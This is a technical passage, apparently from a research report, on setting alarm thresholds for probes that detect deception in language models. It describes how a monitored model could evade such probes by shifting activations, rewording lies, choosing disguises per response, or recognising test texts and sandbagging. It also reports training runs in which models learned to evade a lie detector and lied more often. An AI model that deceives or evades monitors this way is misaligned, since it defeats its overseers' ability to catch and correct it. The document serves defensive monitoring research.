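| 2 | 0.72 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | −0.28 | 61% | 4% |
| 4 | −1.28 | 90% | 0.3% |

At ε = 4, the attacker can give deceptive responses exactly the scores that honest ones have. Any rule that uses only this score and catches 90% of deceptive responses must then flag 90% of honest ones too.

Smoothing can't improve on these figures. Averaging a linear probe's score over noise returns the original score because the noise cancels out. Averaging the alarm's decisions doesn't help either, because a linear probe with a threshold is the worst case in the smoothing proof, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a plane. The smoothing bound therefore gives the same margin as the formula, plus some sampling error. The method that uses one noisy copy per case does much worse because the noise makes the two classes harder to separate. At ε =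 1, even with the best σ, it raises false alarms on about 28% of honest responses instead of 4%.

Probes with hidden layers have no such simple formula. But they are tiny compared with the image networks that were hard to verify, so verification should be practical for many of them.

Larger prediction sets are also less useful with two labels than with many. A set of 59 labels out of 1,000 still rules out 941, but a deception probe's set with more than one label contains both "honest" and "deceptive" and rules out nothing. If the developer also calibrates the honest class to 90% coverage and protects it against changes of the same size, about 24% of unaltered responses in each class get both labels at ε = 2, and 90% do at ε = 4. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set includes "deceptive", every honest response that gets both labels causes a false alarm.

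### Changes to the text, the activations and the weights

A certificate covers changes only at the point in the computation where the developer adds the noise or sets the limit ε. That point could be the input, where a language model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The developer could add noise to the embeddings, run the model up to the probed layer, and certify the score against small changes to the embeddings. But a model that words a lie differently picks other tokens, whose embeddings are a fixed distance from the original ones. The certificate covers the new wording only if the total distance across the changed tokens is at most ε.

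*Text-CRS* (2023), a method for certifying text classifiers, makes this kind of comparison by measuring how far 65,713 words lie from their nearest neighbours in two embedding spaces, to give its certified distances a practical meaning. It also certifies some edits directly, such as deleting up to two words.

Certificates against token edits cover only a few tokens, while a model that rewrites a deceptive answer may change hundreds. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a safety classifier that reads an image and a text together. They chose memes whose image and text each pass as safe alone but are unsafe in combination, and smoothed the text by replacing tokens at random. On 100 examples where at least one method could certify something, smoothing the text alone guaranteed the "unsafe" verdict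 against an average of 3.3 appended tokens, or 1.0 tokens replaced anywhere in the prompt. Delattre and colleagues attribute the low second number to the prompts, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to flip the verdict. Their combined certificate for text and image took about 500 seconds per example on a high-end GPU.

The other option is to set the limit at the activations, as in the table above. This covers any cause, including new wording and new weights, as long as it moves the activations at the probed layer by no more than ε. But the certificate can't be used to work out how far a given cause will move them. For example, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds noise to the internal representation of image classifiers and reports the average distance over which their predictions are certain to hold. That distance is measured inside the network, so it doesn't show how much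 an image or the network's weights would have to change to move the representation that far.

New weights can move activations a long way without harming the probe much. Suppose a deceptive response's activations lie 4 units along *w* and are zero in every other direction. If fine-tuning turns this vector by 35°, it moves by 2.4 units, but its score falls by only 0.7. A certificate has to allow for all 2.4 units because it assumes that the change points directly against *w*. In the example above, lowering the threshold by 2.4 would cause false alarms on 38% of honest responses, compared with 2.3% if it were lowered by 0.7.

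Real activation vectors also contain a lot that is unrelated to deception. If the whole vector is 50 units long, the same turn can move it by up to 30 units, and no threshold is useful with a margin that large.

The pessimistic direction is realistic when training penalises a high probe score, because this pushes the activations against *w*, just as the worst-case attacker would.

### Which norms suffer in high dimensions

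Activation vectors have thousands of entries, and smoothing has known limits in high dimensions. These limits depend on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm, unlike the L2 norm used so far, measures only the largest change to any single entry. Both are Lp norms, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest entries.

A change that alters each of *d* activations by the same amount has an L2 length of √d times that amount. With 4,096 activations, √d is 64, so a certificate for an L2 length of 1 covers a uniform change of at most 1/64 per activation.

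Better noise can't remove this factor. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each entry. They prove that for p > 2, the largest Lp change that such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For the L∞ norm this is 1/√d, which normal noise achieves up to a constant factor. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching conclusion for any noise distribution. Certifying a fixed Lp change with p > 2 requires noise whose variance, on at least 99% of the entries, grows in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p). For the L∞ norm, the variance grows in proportion to *d*, so the noise eventually obscures the signal as *d* grows.

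Both exponents are zero at p = 2, so neither result limits L2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless describes a curse of dimensionality for the L2 norm, citing a bound that contains the factor 1/√d. With normal noise and fixed σ, the other factor in that bound grows roughly as √d, so the certified length need not shrink. The noise vector does get longer as d grows, and the certified change becomes a smaller fraction of it. This is a problem for a deep network that has to keep working under that noise, but not for a linear probe, because noise in 4,096 directions moves the probe's score only through its component along *w*.

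These theorems concern certificates that hold for every classifier, and a particular classifier may be more robust than they imply. For a linear probe, the exact L∞ margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If *w* has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over 4,096 activations, the margin is 64ε. The score can fall by that full amount, so a better proof could not reduce the margin. A probe of the same length that uses only 16 activations has a margin of at most 4ε, though it may separate the classes less well.

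### The missing original

All the robust methods assume that the attacker starts with a case exchangeable with the calibration data and then alters it, an assumption Zargarbashi and colleagues state explicitly. The margin only preserves the 90% coverage that exchangeability already provides.

This account fits an attacker who edits a photograph, because the unedited photograph exists. When a language model produces a new kind of lie, its activations are not an altered version of an earlier set. After an update, a developer can construct something like an original by running the old model on the same text, as Duan did to realign probes. But if the old model would almost never have written that text, its activations on the text are not exchangeable with the calibration cases either.

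The proof holds if calibration-like cases can be paired with deployment cases so that the two cases in each pair lie within ε of each other, even if the deployment cases have no real originals. A strategic model can make this pairing impossible while leaving most of its responses unchanged. Suppose that in deployment, 30% of deceptive responses have scores distributed like honest ones, around 0, and the other 70% still score around 4. No pairing then keeps every case within one unit of its partner, and the robust threshold for ε = 1 detects about 70% of deceptive responses instead of 90%.

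### Declaring a set of distributions

A more flexible approach assumes only that the new distribution belongs to a declared set, rather than modeling an altered case. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a set that suits the last example. They let a share ρ of the cases change in any way, while the scores of the rest move by at most ε. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance between distributions combines these two kinds of change.

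Their guarantee takes n independent calibration scores from one distribution and an independent new score from any distribution in the set. Let q be the kth smallest calibration score, with scores measuring nonconformity as before. If the prediction set includes every label that scores at most q + ε, then

coverage ≥ k/(n+1) − ρ

The proof has three steps.

1. Pair each new case with a case from the calibration distribution, so that the two scores differ by more than ε in at most a share ρ of pairs.
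2. If the partner scores at most q and the pair is not one of these exceptions, the new case scores at most q + ε. The probability of this is at least the share of the calibration distribution at or below q, minus ρ.
3. Averaged over calibration sets, the share at or below q is at least k/(n+1).

Keeping 90% coverage with 99 deceptive responses and ρ = 0.05 requires k = 95, so the alarm threshold is the 5th lowest probe score minus ε. In the normal example with ε = 1, this threshold produces false alarms on about 9% of honest responses, compared with 4% when ρ = 0.

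Setting ε to zero gives back the total variation bound. Setting ρ to zero means that every score moves by at most ε, which is a bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The table above is an example of this second case, because the score of a linear probe with *w* of length 1 can't move further than the activations do. If ρ reaches α, there is again no useful threshold, so the method can't help with the model that disguises 30% of its lies.

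An older version limits how much more or less likely each score can become. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, take the ratio t between a score's probability in use and in calibration. They average a convex function f(t), with f(1) = 0, over the calibration distribution and require this average, called an f-divergence, to be at most some radius r. For f(t) = ½(t − 1)², a threshold that covers a share β of calibration cases covers at least

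β − √(2rβ(1 − β))

of the cases in use. With r = 0.05, coverage of 90% could fall to 80.5%. To keep 90%, the developer has to calibrate at about 96%, which with 99 cases means the third lowest probe score instead of the 10th.

An f-divergence set with a finite radius excludes scores that were impossible during calibration, whereas the Lévy–Prokhorov set allows them. The f-divergence set also treats all shifts alike. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* objects that it doesn't separate a change in the inputs from a change in how labels relate to them, so a developer who expects only the first must still guard against both. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning safely in changed surroundings, treats f-divergence and Lévy–Prokhorov sets as alternative ways to compute the same safety margin.

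An attack shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, so one can also express smoothing in terms of f-divergences. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that most choices of f give looser bounds. At ε/σ = 0.5, 90% coverage can fall to 78% under the exact smoothing bound, and to 72% under a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common f-divergence.

### Where the radius comes from

The guarantees don't determine how large ε, ρ or r should be. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the amount of shift a fundamental challenge and offer a method they describe as heuristic. They look for slices of the calibration data with poor coverage, such as the points within a range of values along some direction in the inputs. They then loosen the threshold until, for most directions, even the worst sufficiently large slice reaches the target coverage, and use the corresponding radius. The idea is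 that future data might differ from present data about as much as parts of the present data differ from each other.

This is a sensible guess for accidental shifts, such as a new mix of users. It has little basis if a model changes its behaviour only after calibration, because no slice of the calibration data resembles the later behaviour.

Aolaritei and colleagues had an easier task in their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, because they created the shifts themselves. They added noise of known size to the images and changed a known share of the labels, up to 5%. The share gave them ρ directly. To get ε, they also needed the factor by which a change in the image can affect the score. The theoretical limit on this factor was too loose to use, so they set it to 2 by hand, and coverage held.

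They also tested a natural shift, using wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, and mapped which combinations of ε and ρ would have kept coverage at 90%. This map requires labelled photographs from the new cameras, and anyone with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

### Comparing the margin with measured movement

A developer can still use a certificate to see how far the scores can move before the guarantee stops holding. Suppose a developer in the normal example accepts false alarms on 5% of honest responses. The threshold can then be as low as 1.64, which leaves a margin of 1.07 standard deviations. The developer can't measure the miss rate in real use, but can measure how far the scores move by running the same reference texts through the model under different conditions.

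The neurofeedback experiments suggest roughly how such a comparison might turn out. If the reference scores of Baldelli and colleagues were normally distributed, one of their points would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The largest deliberate shift they found on fixed text, 1.8 points, would use less than a tenth of the margin, but an unintended drift of 30 points over a long conversation would exceed it. For the models they tested, the margin would therefore cover deliberate control on fixed text but not drift over long conversations, unless the developer also calibrated on late replies.

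The comparison should use the change in each response's score rather than the average change or how far the activations move. If the scores of 95% of deceptive reference responses drop by no more than half a standard deviation, the Lévy–Prokhorov guarantee with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05 covers the change, with about 3% false alarms. The 95% is an estimate, so ρ should be larger when the reference set is small.

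After an update, rerunning the labelled reference texts and recalibrating is simpler than relying on the margin and gives a tighter threshold. The margin is more useful between recalibrations, when the developer can keep checking whether the scores have moved too far. But the check covers only responses that the model processes the same way as the reference texts. If a model recognises those texts, it can leave their scores unchanged and still produce low-scoring deception elsewhere.

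## Guarantees against a declared set of strategic reactions

A margin for changes of size ε covers every change up to that size, including many that would gain the model nothing. Alternatively, the developer can consider what the model could gain, list the ways it might react to the monitor, and calibrate against the worst of them. This approach comes from research on how people adapt to classifiers used to judge them.

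### Benefit and cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game. A designer publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected person gains 2 by being accepted, so they change their features only if some accepted set of features y costs less than 2 to reach. For example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

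The developer can allow for this in advance. Suppose a model gains B by avoiding an alarm and loses k for each point by which it lowers its probe score. The model then disguises every deceptive response that scores less than B/k above the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold by B/k, any response that scored at or above the old threshold is no longer worth disguising. This margin is like the ones for bounded changes, but its size depends on the model's incentives.

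With several features, the best classifier can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like those in the books example, where the cost of a state doesn't depend on how a person reached it. For general costs, they prove that even finding a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for classifiers that are only locally optimal.

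For a language model, benefit and cost are easiest to identify during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe to help label training data. A missed lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a caught lie −1. If the probe catches a lie with probability d, the lie is worth 2 − 3d on average, which is more than a truthful answer when d is below one third. The cost was a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

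When the model could explore by generating its own answers during training, some versions learned to evade the probe and lied more than 85% of the time. Training produced honest models instead when the probe was accurate enough or the penalty was strong enough. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports honest models under strong penalties, in a coding task where models had an incentive to cheat on tests.

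After training, the model no longer receives a reward for each answer. It would then benefit from evading the monitor only if the lie served some goal, and evasion might make the lie less convincing or require extra reasoning. A developer cannot directly measure the benefit or these drawbacks.

The standard game also assumes that people know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate it from examples. A monitored model is usually closer to this case, since it sees neither *w* nor the threshold. But Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions.

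### One model instead of many people

Fully informed, rational people would move exactly to the decision boundary or not at all. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that scores should then pile up at the threshold, which often doesn't happen. In American credit data from 2003, the score distribution has no jump at 620, a common cut-off for loans. Scores in New York's school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs while teachers could adjust their students' marks, but the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

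Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore assume that each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with errors that are independent across people. In a large population, these errors average out, so the overall response is smooth.

Errors may not average out across a language model's responses, because the same weights produce all of them. If the model has learned an effective disguise, it may use it in thousands of conversations at once. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has learned the disguise, they can't assume that 5% of responses will use it. The guarantee therefore has to hold for each possible reaction, not just on average.

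### The quantile of the worst scores

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gives a guarantee of this kind. It represents a reaction as a function Δ, possibly random, that turns a case's features x into altered features Δ(x). The developer follows these steps:

1. Declare a set D of reactions, including the option of changing nothing.
2. Apply every reaction in D to each calibration case, and keep the case's highest nonconformity score.
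3. Take the one of these n worst scores at the usual rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as the threshold.
4. Score each new case as it arrives, without simulating any reactions, and include every label that scores at most the threshold.

If the n+1 cases are exchangeable before anyone reacts, then

P(the set for Δ(x) contains the true label for every Δ in D) ≥ 1 − α

Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated on worst-case scores, and the same reasoning applies here. The n+1 worst scores are exchangeable, and the sets contain the true label under every reaction exactly when the new case's worst score is at most the threshold.

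The guarantee holds even if the model picks the declared reaction that works best on each case, because "for every Δ" is inside the probability. Calibrating separately for each reaction and using the loosest threshold, as Doula and Mühlhäuser did for quantization and temperature, would not protect against this. With three reactions and a 10% target, each reaction could hide a different tenth of the deceptive responses, so a model that chose the right one each time could get up to 30% of them past the alarm.

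### An example with 19 deceptive responses

Suppose a developer has 19 labelled deceptive responses and wants to miss at most 10% of deception. The declared reactions are leaving the response unchanged, making the lie vaguer, and adding a justification before it. The developer produces all three versions of each response, runs them through the model and records the probe scores. Four responses have the following scores, and the other 15 score at least 2.1 in every version.

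| Response | Unchanged | Vaguer | Justified | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The worst case for the alarm is the lowest probe score, so the developer keeps the last column. The rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest nonconformity score belongs to the response with the second lowest probe score, so the alarm goes off at 0.7 or more. It misses a new deceptive response only if the lowest of that response's three scores is among the two lowest of the 20, and the probability of this is at most 10%. The calibration uses only deceptive responses, and Csillag and colleagues prove a single-label version of their theorem that covers this case.

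Ordinary calibration on the unchanged responses would have set the threshold at 1.5. A model that chose the best reaction for each response would then have hidden all four responses in the table. Calibrating separately for each reaction gives thresholds of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1. At 1.1, the lowest of these, no single reaction hides more than one of the 19 responses, but a model that chose a reaction for each response could hide both A and B.

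The stricter guarantee causes more false alarms. If honest scores followed a standard normal distribution, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.7 would raise the false alarm rate from about 7% to 24%.

With only 19 cases, the threshold also depends heavily on which cases happen to be drawn. If the responses are independent draws and the model always picks its best disguise, there is about an 8% chance that the long-run detection rate is below 80%. Csillag and colleagues also give a general bound that holds with a chosen confidence over the draw of the calibration set. At 95% confidence, it guarantees only 62% detection here, while an exact calculation that assumes no tied scores gives about 77%.

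### Reactions to the threshold itself

The declared reactions may depend on the score function but not on the calibrated threshold, so the guarantee covers a model that knows *w* exactly. The threshold is computed from the calibration cases, so a reaction that depended on it would treat those cases differently from the new case, and their worst scores would no longer be exchangeable.

Despite this restriction, Csillag and colleagues can cover the rational agents of strategic classification, who move only just past the threshold. They declare the reaction to every threshold that calibration might produce, so the set already contains the model's actual reaction to the final threshold.

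In the example with benefit B and cost k, the set would contain reductions of every size up to B/k. The worst score of each response is its original score minus B/k, so the threshold falls by B/k, the same margin as without the workaround. In other cases, the workaround could lower the threshold further than necessary, because the set would also cover reactions to thresholds that the developer never uses.

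### Disguises that change the label

The theorem also assumes that a reaction leaves the true label unchanged. Csillag and colleagues call this restrictive but typical of the field, and leave reactions that change the label to future work. Buying books that a child never reads satisfies the assumption because it doesn't make the child a better student, whereas hiring a tutor might. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) separate the two kinds of change in simulated job applications, where getting more education improves an applicant's real qualification but overstating years of coding experience improves only the score.

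Rewriting an answer can easily change whether it is deceptive. Suppose a model falsely reports that a program passed all its tests. Changing the report to "The program should work" might still mislead the user, while "I didn't run every test" might be an honest correction. If the developer labels an honest rewrite as a disguised lie, its low score can make the threshold too low. The bound on misses still holds, but the alarm flags more honest responses.

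The developer can avoid this by labelling every version and taking the lowest score among those that are still deceptive. The rank argument still works because the calculation is the same for every case. In the example, this means labelling 57 texts instead of 19.

An average error rate for these labels isn't enough, because a model could favour the kind of rewrite that reviewers wrongly call honest. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an online platform wants to pass a safety audit and can choose between equivalent versions of a harmful post. Even if reviewers agree on most versions, the platform can show people only the disputed ones.

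The opposite change is more serious. A model that has found a wording the probe misses might lie where it would otherwise have told the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's training set-up, undetected lies earned more reward than truthful answers, so a model that could evade detection could increase its reward by lying more often. The calibration set contains only altered versions of deceptive responses, so the 10% bound doesn't cover a lie that replaces an honest response, even if its wording is on the declared list.

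### What an undeclared reaction can cost

Let Δ* be the model's real reaction, which may depend on the threshold. Csillag and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (distance from Δ* to the nearest declared reaction)

The distance between two reactions is the total variation distance between the altered versions they produce of the same case, averaged over cases. The guaranteed coverage falls by this distance, as in the earlier bound for shifted scores.

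If the declared and real reactions are both deterministic, the distance for a case is 1 whenever the two altered versions differ, even by one word. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise declaring random reactions, whose possible results can overlap with those of the real one. This helps when the data has a few numerical features, but much less with text. Two models that rewrite the same 200-word answer will almost never produce identical wording, so the distance stays close to 1 and the bound becomes vacuous.

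The same argument works with the distance between the resulting probe scores, which is never larger and could be much smaller. Two rewrites with no sentence in common might get nearly the same score. But measuring this distance requires examples of the real reaction, and a developer who has those can add them to the list.

### Tests on tabular data

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, on subjects such as spam, credit, income and wine quality. They simulated reactions either by maximising benefit minus cost or by a random search that tried two small changes at each step and kept the better one. They used models trained normally and models retrained ten times on data altered by simulated reactions. With a 90% target, coverage under the worst declared reaction was as follows.

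| Dataset and reactions | Model | Standard conformal | Strategic conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, benefit minus cost | Normal | 15% | 91% |
| Spam, benefit minus cost | Retrained | 40% | 90% |
| Student dropout, random search | Normal | 49% | 92% |
| Student dropout, random search | Retrained | 75% | 92% |
| All 36 combinations | Both | 6–78% | 87–92% |

Prediction sets often grew a lot. On the income data, which has only two labels, the average set for the normally trained model grew by about 1.7 labels, so most people's sets contained both labels. Retraining reduced the growth to about one label. On the spam data, it reduced the growth from 1.06 labels to 0.38 under the first kind of reaction.

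In these tests, the researchers generated the reactions with the same procedure they had used for calibration. The results therefore confirm the theorem, but they don't show that a developer can predict how real spammers or borrowers behave.

Further tests varied the reactions. Coverage met the target when the simulated people searched for fewer steps than the calibration allowed for, but generally fell below it when they searched for more, unless the calibration already included so many steps that further ones changed little. Adding a little random noise to the reactions did little harm, but adding a lot broke the guarantee. The retrained models, which had given smaller sets, were more sensitive to this noise, so their advantage depended more on declaring the right reactions.

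*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* criticises the method because sets that cover the worst reaction may be needlessly large if people settle into a milder one. It recommends calibrating on the settled behaviour where possible and keeping worst-case sets for situations where the response is unknown. An untested model that might be deceptive seems closer to the second situation.

### Building the list for a language model

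For text, a developer can use a language model to produce the reactions, as Csillag and colleagues suggest. To apply their random search to a probe, the developer could have a model rewrite a deceptive answer ten times, run each version through the monitored model, keep the one with the lowest probe score, and repeat. The developer adds all the intermediate versions to the declared set so that it covers both weak and strong attempts at evasion. The developer can also train a copy of the monitored model to evade the probe, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, then give it the same prompts and keep the answers that are still deceptive.

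Calculating the supposed best reaction from a formula is less reliable. Xie and colleagues compared a standard formula with advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, such as loans and law school admissions. The language models weren't given the decision rule, but on average their advice worked about as well as the formula in most settings, and GPT-5's worked better in two. The formula used a simplified version of the decision rule, so an adviser could find a better response than the one it produced.

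Burnat and Davidson set out a procedure for deciding which rewrites count as equivalent.

1. Choose a limited family of changes, such as paraphrases, and the properties that must stay fixed.
2. Generate pairs of versions.
3. Have people judge whether each pair keeps the relevant meaning, and drop the disputed pairs.
4. Publish the resulting groups, together with the results under a stricter standard.

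They then give every version the highest risk score in its group, which is the same worst-case idea without the conformal calibration. In one artificial example, a platform that had to keep its average score at or below 0.10 could show only harmful posts by choosing low-scoring versions. Under the group scores, the most profitable mix of posts that met the limit contained no harmful ones. Burnat and Davidson also warn that many small steps can change the meaning even if each one seems to preserve it. A long random search has this problem, so the developer has to check the final rewrites against the original lie.

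The developer also has to choose the list of reactions without looking at the calibration scores. Dropping a reaction because it lowers the threshold too far would void the guarantee and leave the alarm vulnerable to the reaction that best evades it.

Once the list is written, the developer can test it by searching for reactions it omits. Suppose a source, such as a team of testers or another model, makes 299 independent attempts and none produces a reaction that evades the alarm. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of attempts from that source would succeed. But a model that can try many times needs only one success. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 299 attempts will probably all fail, but a model that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

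The figure also applies only to attempts from that source. Testers who write paraphrases learn little about disguises that a model might pick up in training. If the monitored model produces the attempts, it might not show its full ability, either because it recognises the test and holds back or because nobody has found the prompt that brings the ability out. In the neurofeedback experiments, none of the eight models learned to lower the monitors' scores on fixed text, but that finding covers only those models and the instructions they received.

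When a search finds a new reaction, the developer can add it to the list and recalibrate. The added reaction can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. If searches keep finding new reactions, nearly every lie will eventually have a version that scores like an honest answer, and the guarantee will hold only if the alarm flags almost everything. The developer then needs a better probe, because extending the list can't make the current probe's scores separate lies from honest answers again.

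## Repeated recalibration when the model adapts to the monitor

A better probe separates lies from honest answers only until the model adapts to it. A developer who keeps training a monitored model can end up repeating the same cycle: deploy a probe, let the model change, collect new labelled responses, refit the probe and reset the threshold. A declared set of reactions covers one round of adaptation, but each recalibration gives the model a new probe and threshold to react to.

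Suppose honest scores follow a standard normal distribution. Before anyone monitors the model, deceptive scores average 4, also with a standard deviation of 1. Once an alarm with threshold T is running, deceptive scores average 2 + T/2, so a lower threshold leads to lower deceptive scores. The developer calibrates for 90% detection with plenty of data, the model reacts, and the developer recalibrates on the new scores.

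| Round | Threshold | Average deceptive score after the reaction | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.36 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 3.04 | 83% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.76 | 2.88 | 87% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.80 | 88% | 5.5% |
| Limit | 1.44 | 2.72 | 90% | 7.5% |

The loop of recalibration and adaptation converges, and the alarm then catches 90% of deceptive responses. In every earlier round it catches fewer, even though each calibration was correct for the data it used.

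If the model reacts more strongly, the threshold never settles. Suppose the average deceptive score is always 0.64 above the current threshold. The monitor then detects 74% of deceptive responses in every round, and each recalibration lowers the threshold by 0.64. By the sixth round, the monitor flags 68% of honest responses.

### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies loops of this kind for predictors in general. In one example, a bank expects an applicant to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In that paper, D(f) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying the predictor f. Here f is the probe, and D(f) is the distribution of activations and labels for the responses the model gives while that probe is in use.

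A predictor f* is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(f*), the data that result from deploying f*. Refitting on those data returns f*, so the loop stops.

A stable predictor is not necessarily the best one. In another of their examples, a forecast pushes the outcome towards what it predicts. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a lower average loss, even though the event then happens only 77% of the time, because it makes the outcome more predictable. Similarly, a stable probe could make more errors than another probe that refitting would never find.

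There may also be no stable predictor. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. With each refit, the forecast switches between 1 and 0, and it never settles. A monitored model could produce the same pattern if it had two ways to disguise its activations and always used the one that the current probe misses.

Whether refitting converges depends on how strongly the data react. Let K be the largest distance that the data move per unit of change in the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that cases have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss also matter: γ is its smallest curvature, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the predictor or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable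 predictor by at most

Kβ/γ

If this factor is below 1, refitting converges to a single stable predictor. In the opening example, the corresponding factor is one half. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

### Coverage near the stable point

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Ahmed Mahrous and Roberto Di Pietro ask what conformal prediction can guarantee once the loop has settled. They call the stable point an equilibrium and assume that one exists. Their measure of sensitivity, L, uses total variation distance instead of Wasserstein distance. For any two predictors f and g,

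d(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · (distance between f and g)

For linear probes, the distance between f and g could be the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

A developer will rarely hit the equilibrium exactly. The transfer theorem says what happens if the final probe f̂ lies within ε of it. The developer fixes f̂, deploys it, collects new labelled cases from D(f̂) and calibrates on them. The resulting prediction sets then satisfy

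coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − Lε

The proof has two steps. First, the calibration cases and a new case from D(f̂) are exchangeable, so coverage under D(f̂) is at least 1 − α. Second, moving from D(f̂) to D(f*) lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between them, which is at most Lε.

With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage at equilibrium is at least 88%.

The first step is useful to a developer because, while f̂ stays in use, the data come from D(f̂), and coverage there is the full 90%, however far f̂ is from equilibrium. The term Lε matters only if the data keep drifting towards D(f*). On this account, a developer who stops refitting and calibrates on fresh responses doesn't need an equilibrium.

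But this assumes that D depends on the predictor f and not on the calibrated threshold, and that assumption suits monitors badly. In the opening example, the model reacts to the threshold, so resetting the threshold changes the data again, and the calibration cases no longer match the new cases.

### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited number of cases can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every environment with that sensitivity. A prediction set is informative if it leaves out at least one label.

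Their proof uses a predictor that outputs a single forecast θ, the probability that the label is 1. Let e be a tiny number.

- In environment A, the probability of label 1 is θ + e, up to a maximum of 1 − e.
- In environment B, it is θ − e, down to a minimum of e.

Both environments have L = 1, because the total variation distance between two coins is the difference between their probabilities of heads, which here never exceeds the change in θ. With unlimited data, each refit would raise the forecast by e in A until it reached 1 − e, and lower it by e in B until it reached e. At equilibrium, nearly every label is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the only informative set with 90% coverage is {1} in A and {0} in B.

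The developer has to work out whether the environment is A or B. Suppose e is 0.00005 and the developer can label 1,000 cases. At a forecast of 0.5, label 1 has a probability of 50.005% in A and 49.995% in B, and the developer can't detect such a small difference with 1,000 cases. Trying other forecasts doesn't help enough. The only safe output is the set with both labels, so the monitor would raise an alarm on every response.

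The theorem concerns the worst-case environment, which in the proof depends on the developer's budget. For 100,000 cases, e has to be even smaller, because if e stays fixed, A and B can eventually be distinguished with enough data. An L above 1 therefore means that L alone can't rule out calibration failure for a particular model, not that calibration must fail.

### The price in data

Below L = 1, a guarantee is possible, but feedback makes it more expensive. Suppose the probability of label 1 is a + Lθ in one environment and a + δ + Lθ in another. At any given forecast, the two differ by δ. The stable forecasts are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), which differ by

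δ/(1 − L)

At L = 0.9, a difference of one percentage point at each forecast becomes ten points at equilibrium. To halve an estimation error, a developer needs about four times as much data, so keeping the error at equilibrium fixed multiplies the data requirement by roughly

1/(1 − L)²

This factor is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. If 1,000 deceptive responses would be enough without feedback, the formula gives 100,000 at L = 0.9. If one conversation in a hundred contains a deceptive response, someone would have to label about ten million conversations to find that many.

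The formula describes only how the number of cases required grows. In simulations with L up to 0.7, Mahrous and Di Pietro counted the cases needed to bring the miss rate within two percentage points of its target. The fitted curve was 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 cases without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The extra cases are needed to find the equilibrium, since calibrating a fixed probe on its own data takes no more cases than usual.

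### How cheap manipulation raises L

L depends on how easily people, or a model, can change what the predictor reads. In an example by Mahrous and Di Pietro, someone with features x wants a high score θ·x′ and pays c‖x′ − x‖² to change x into x′. The best choice maximises

θ·x′ − c‖x′ − x‖²

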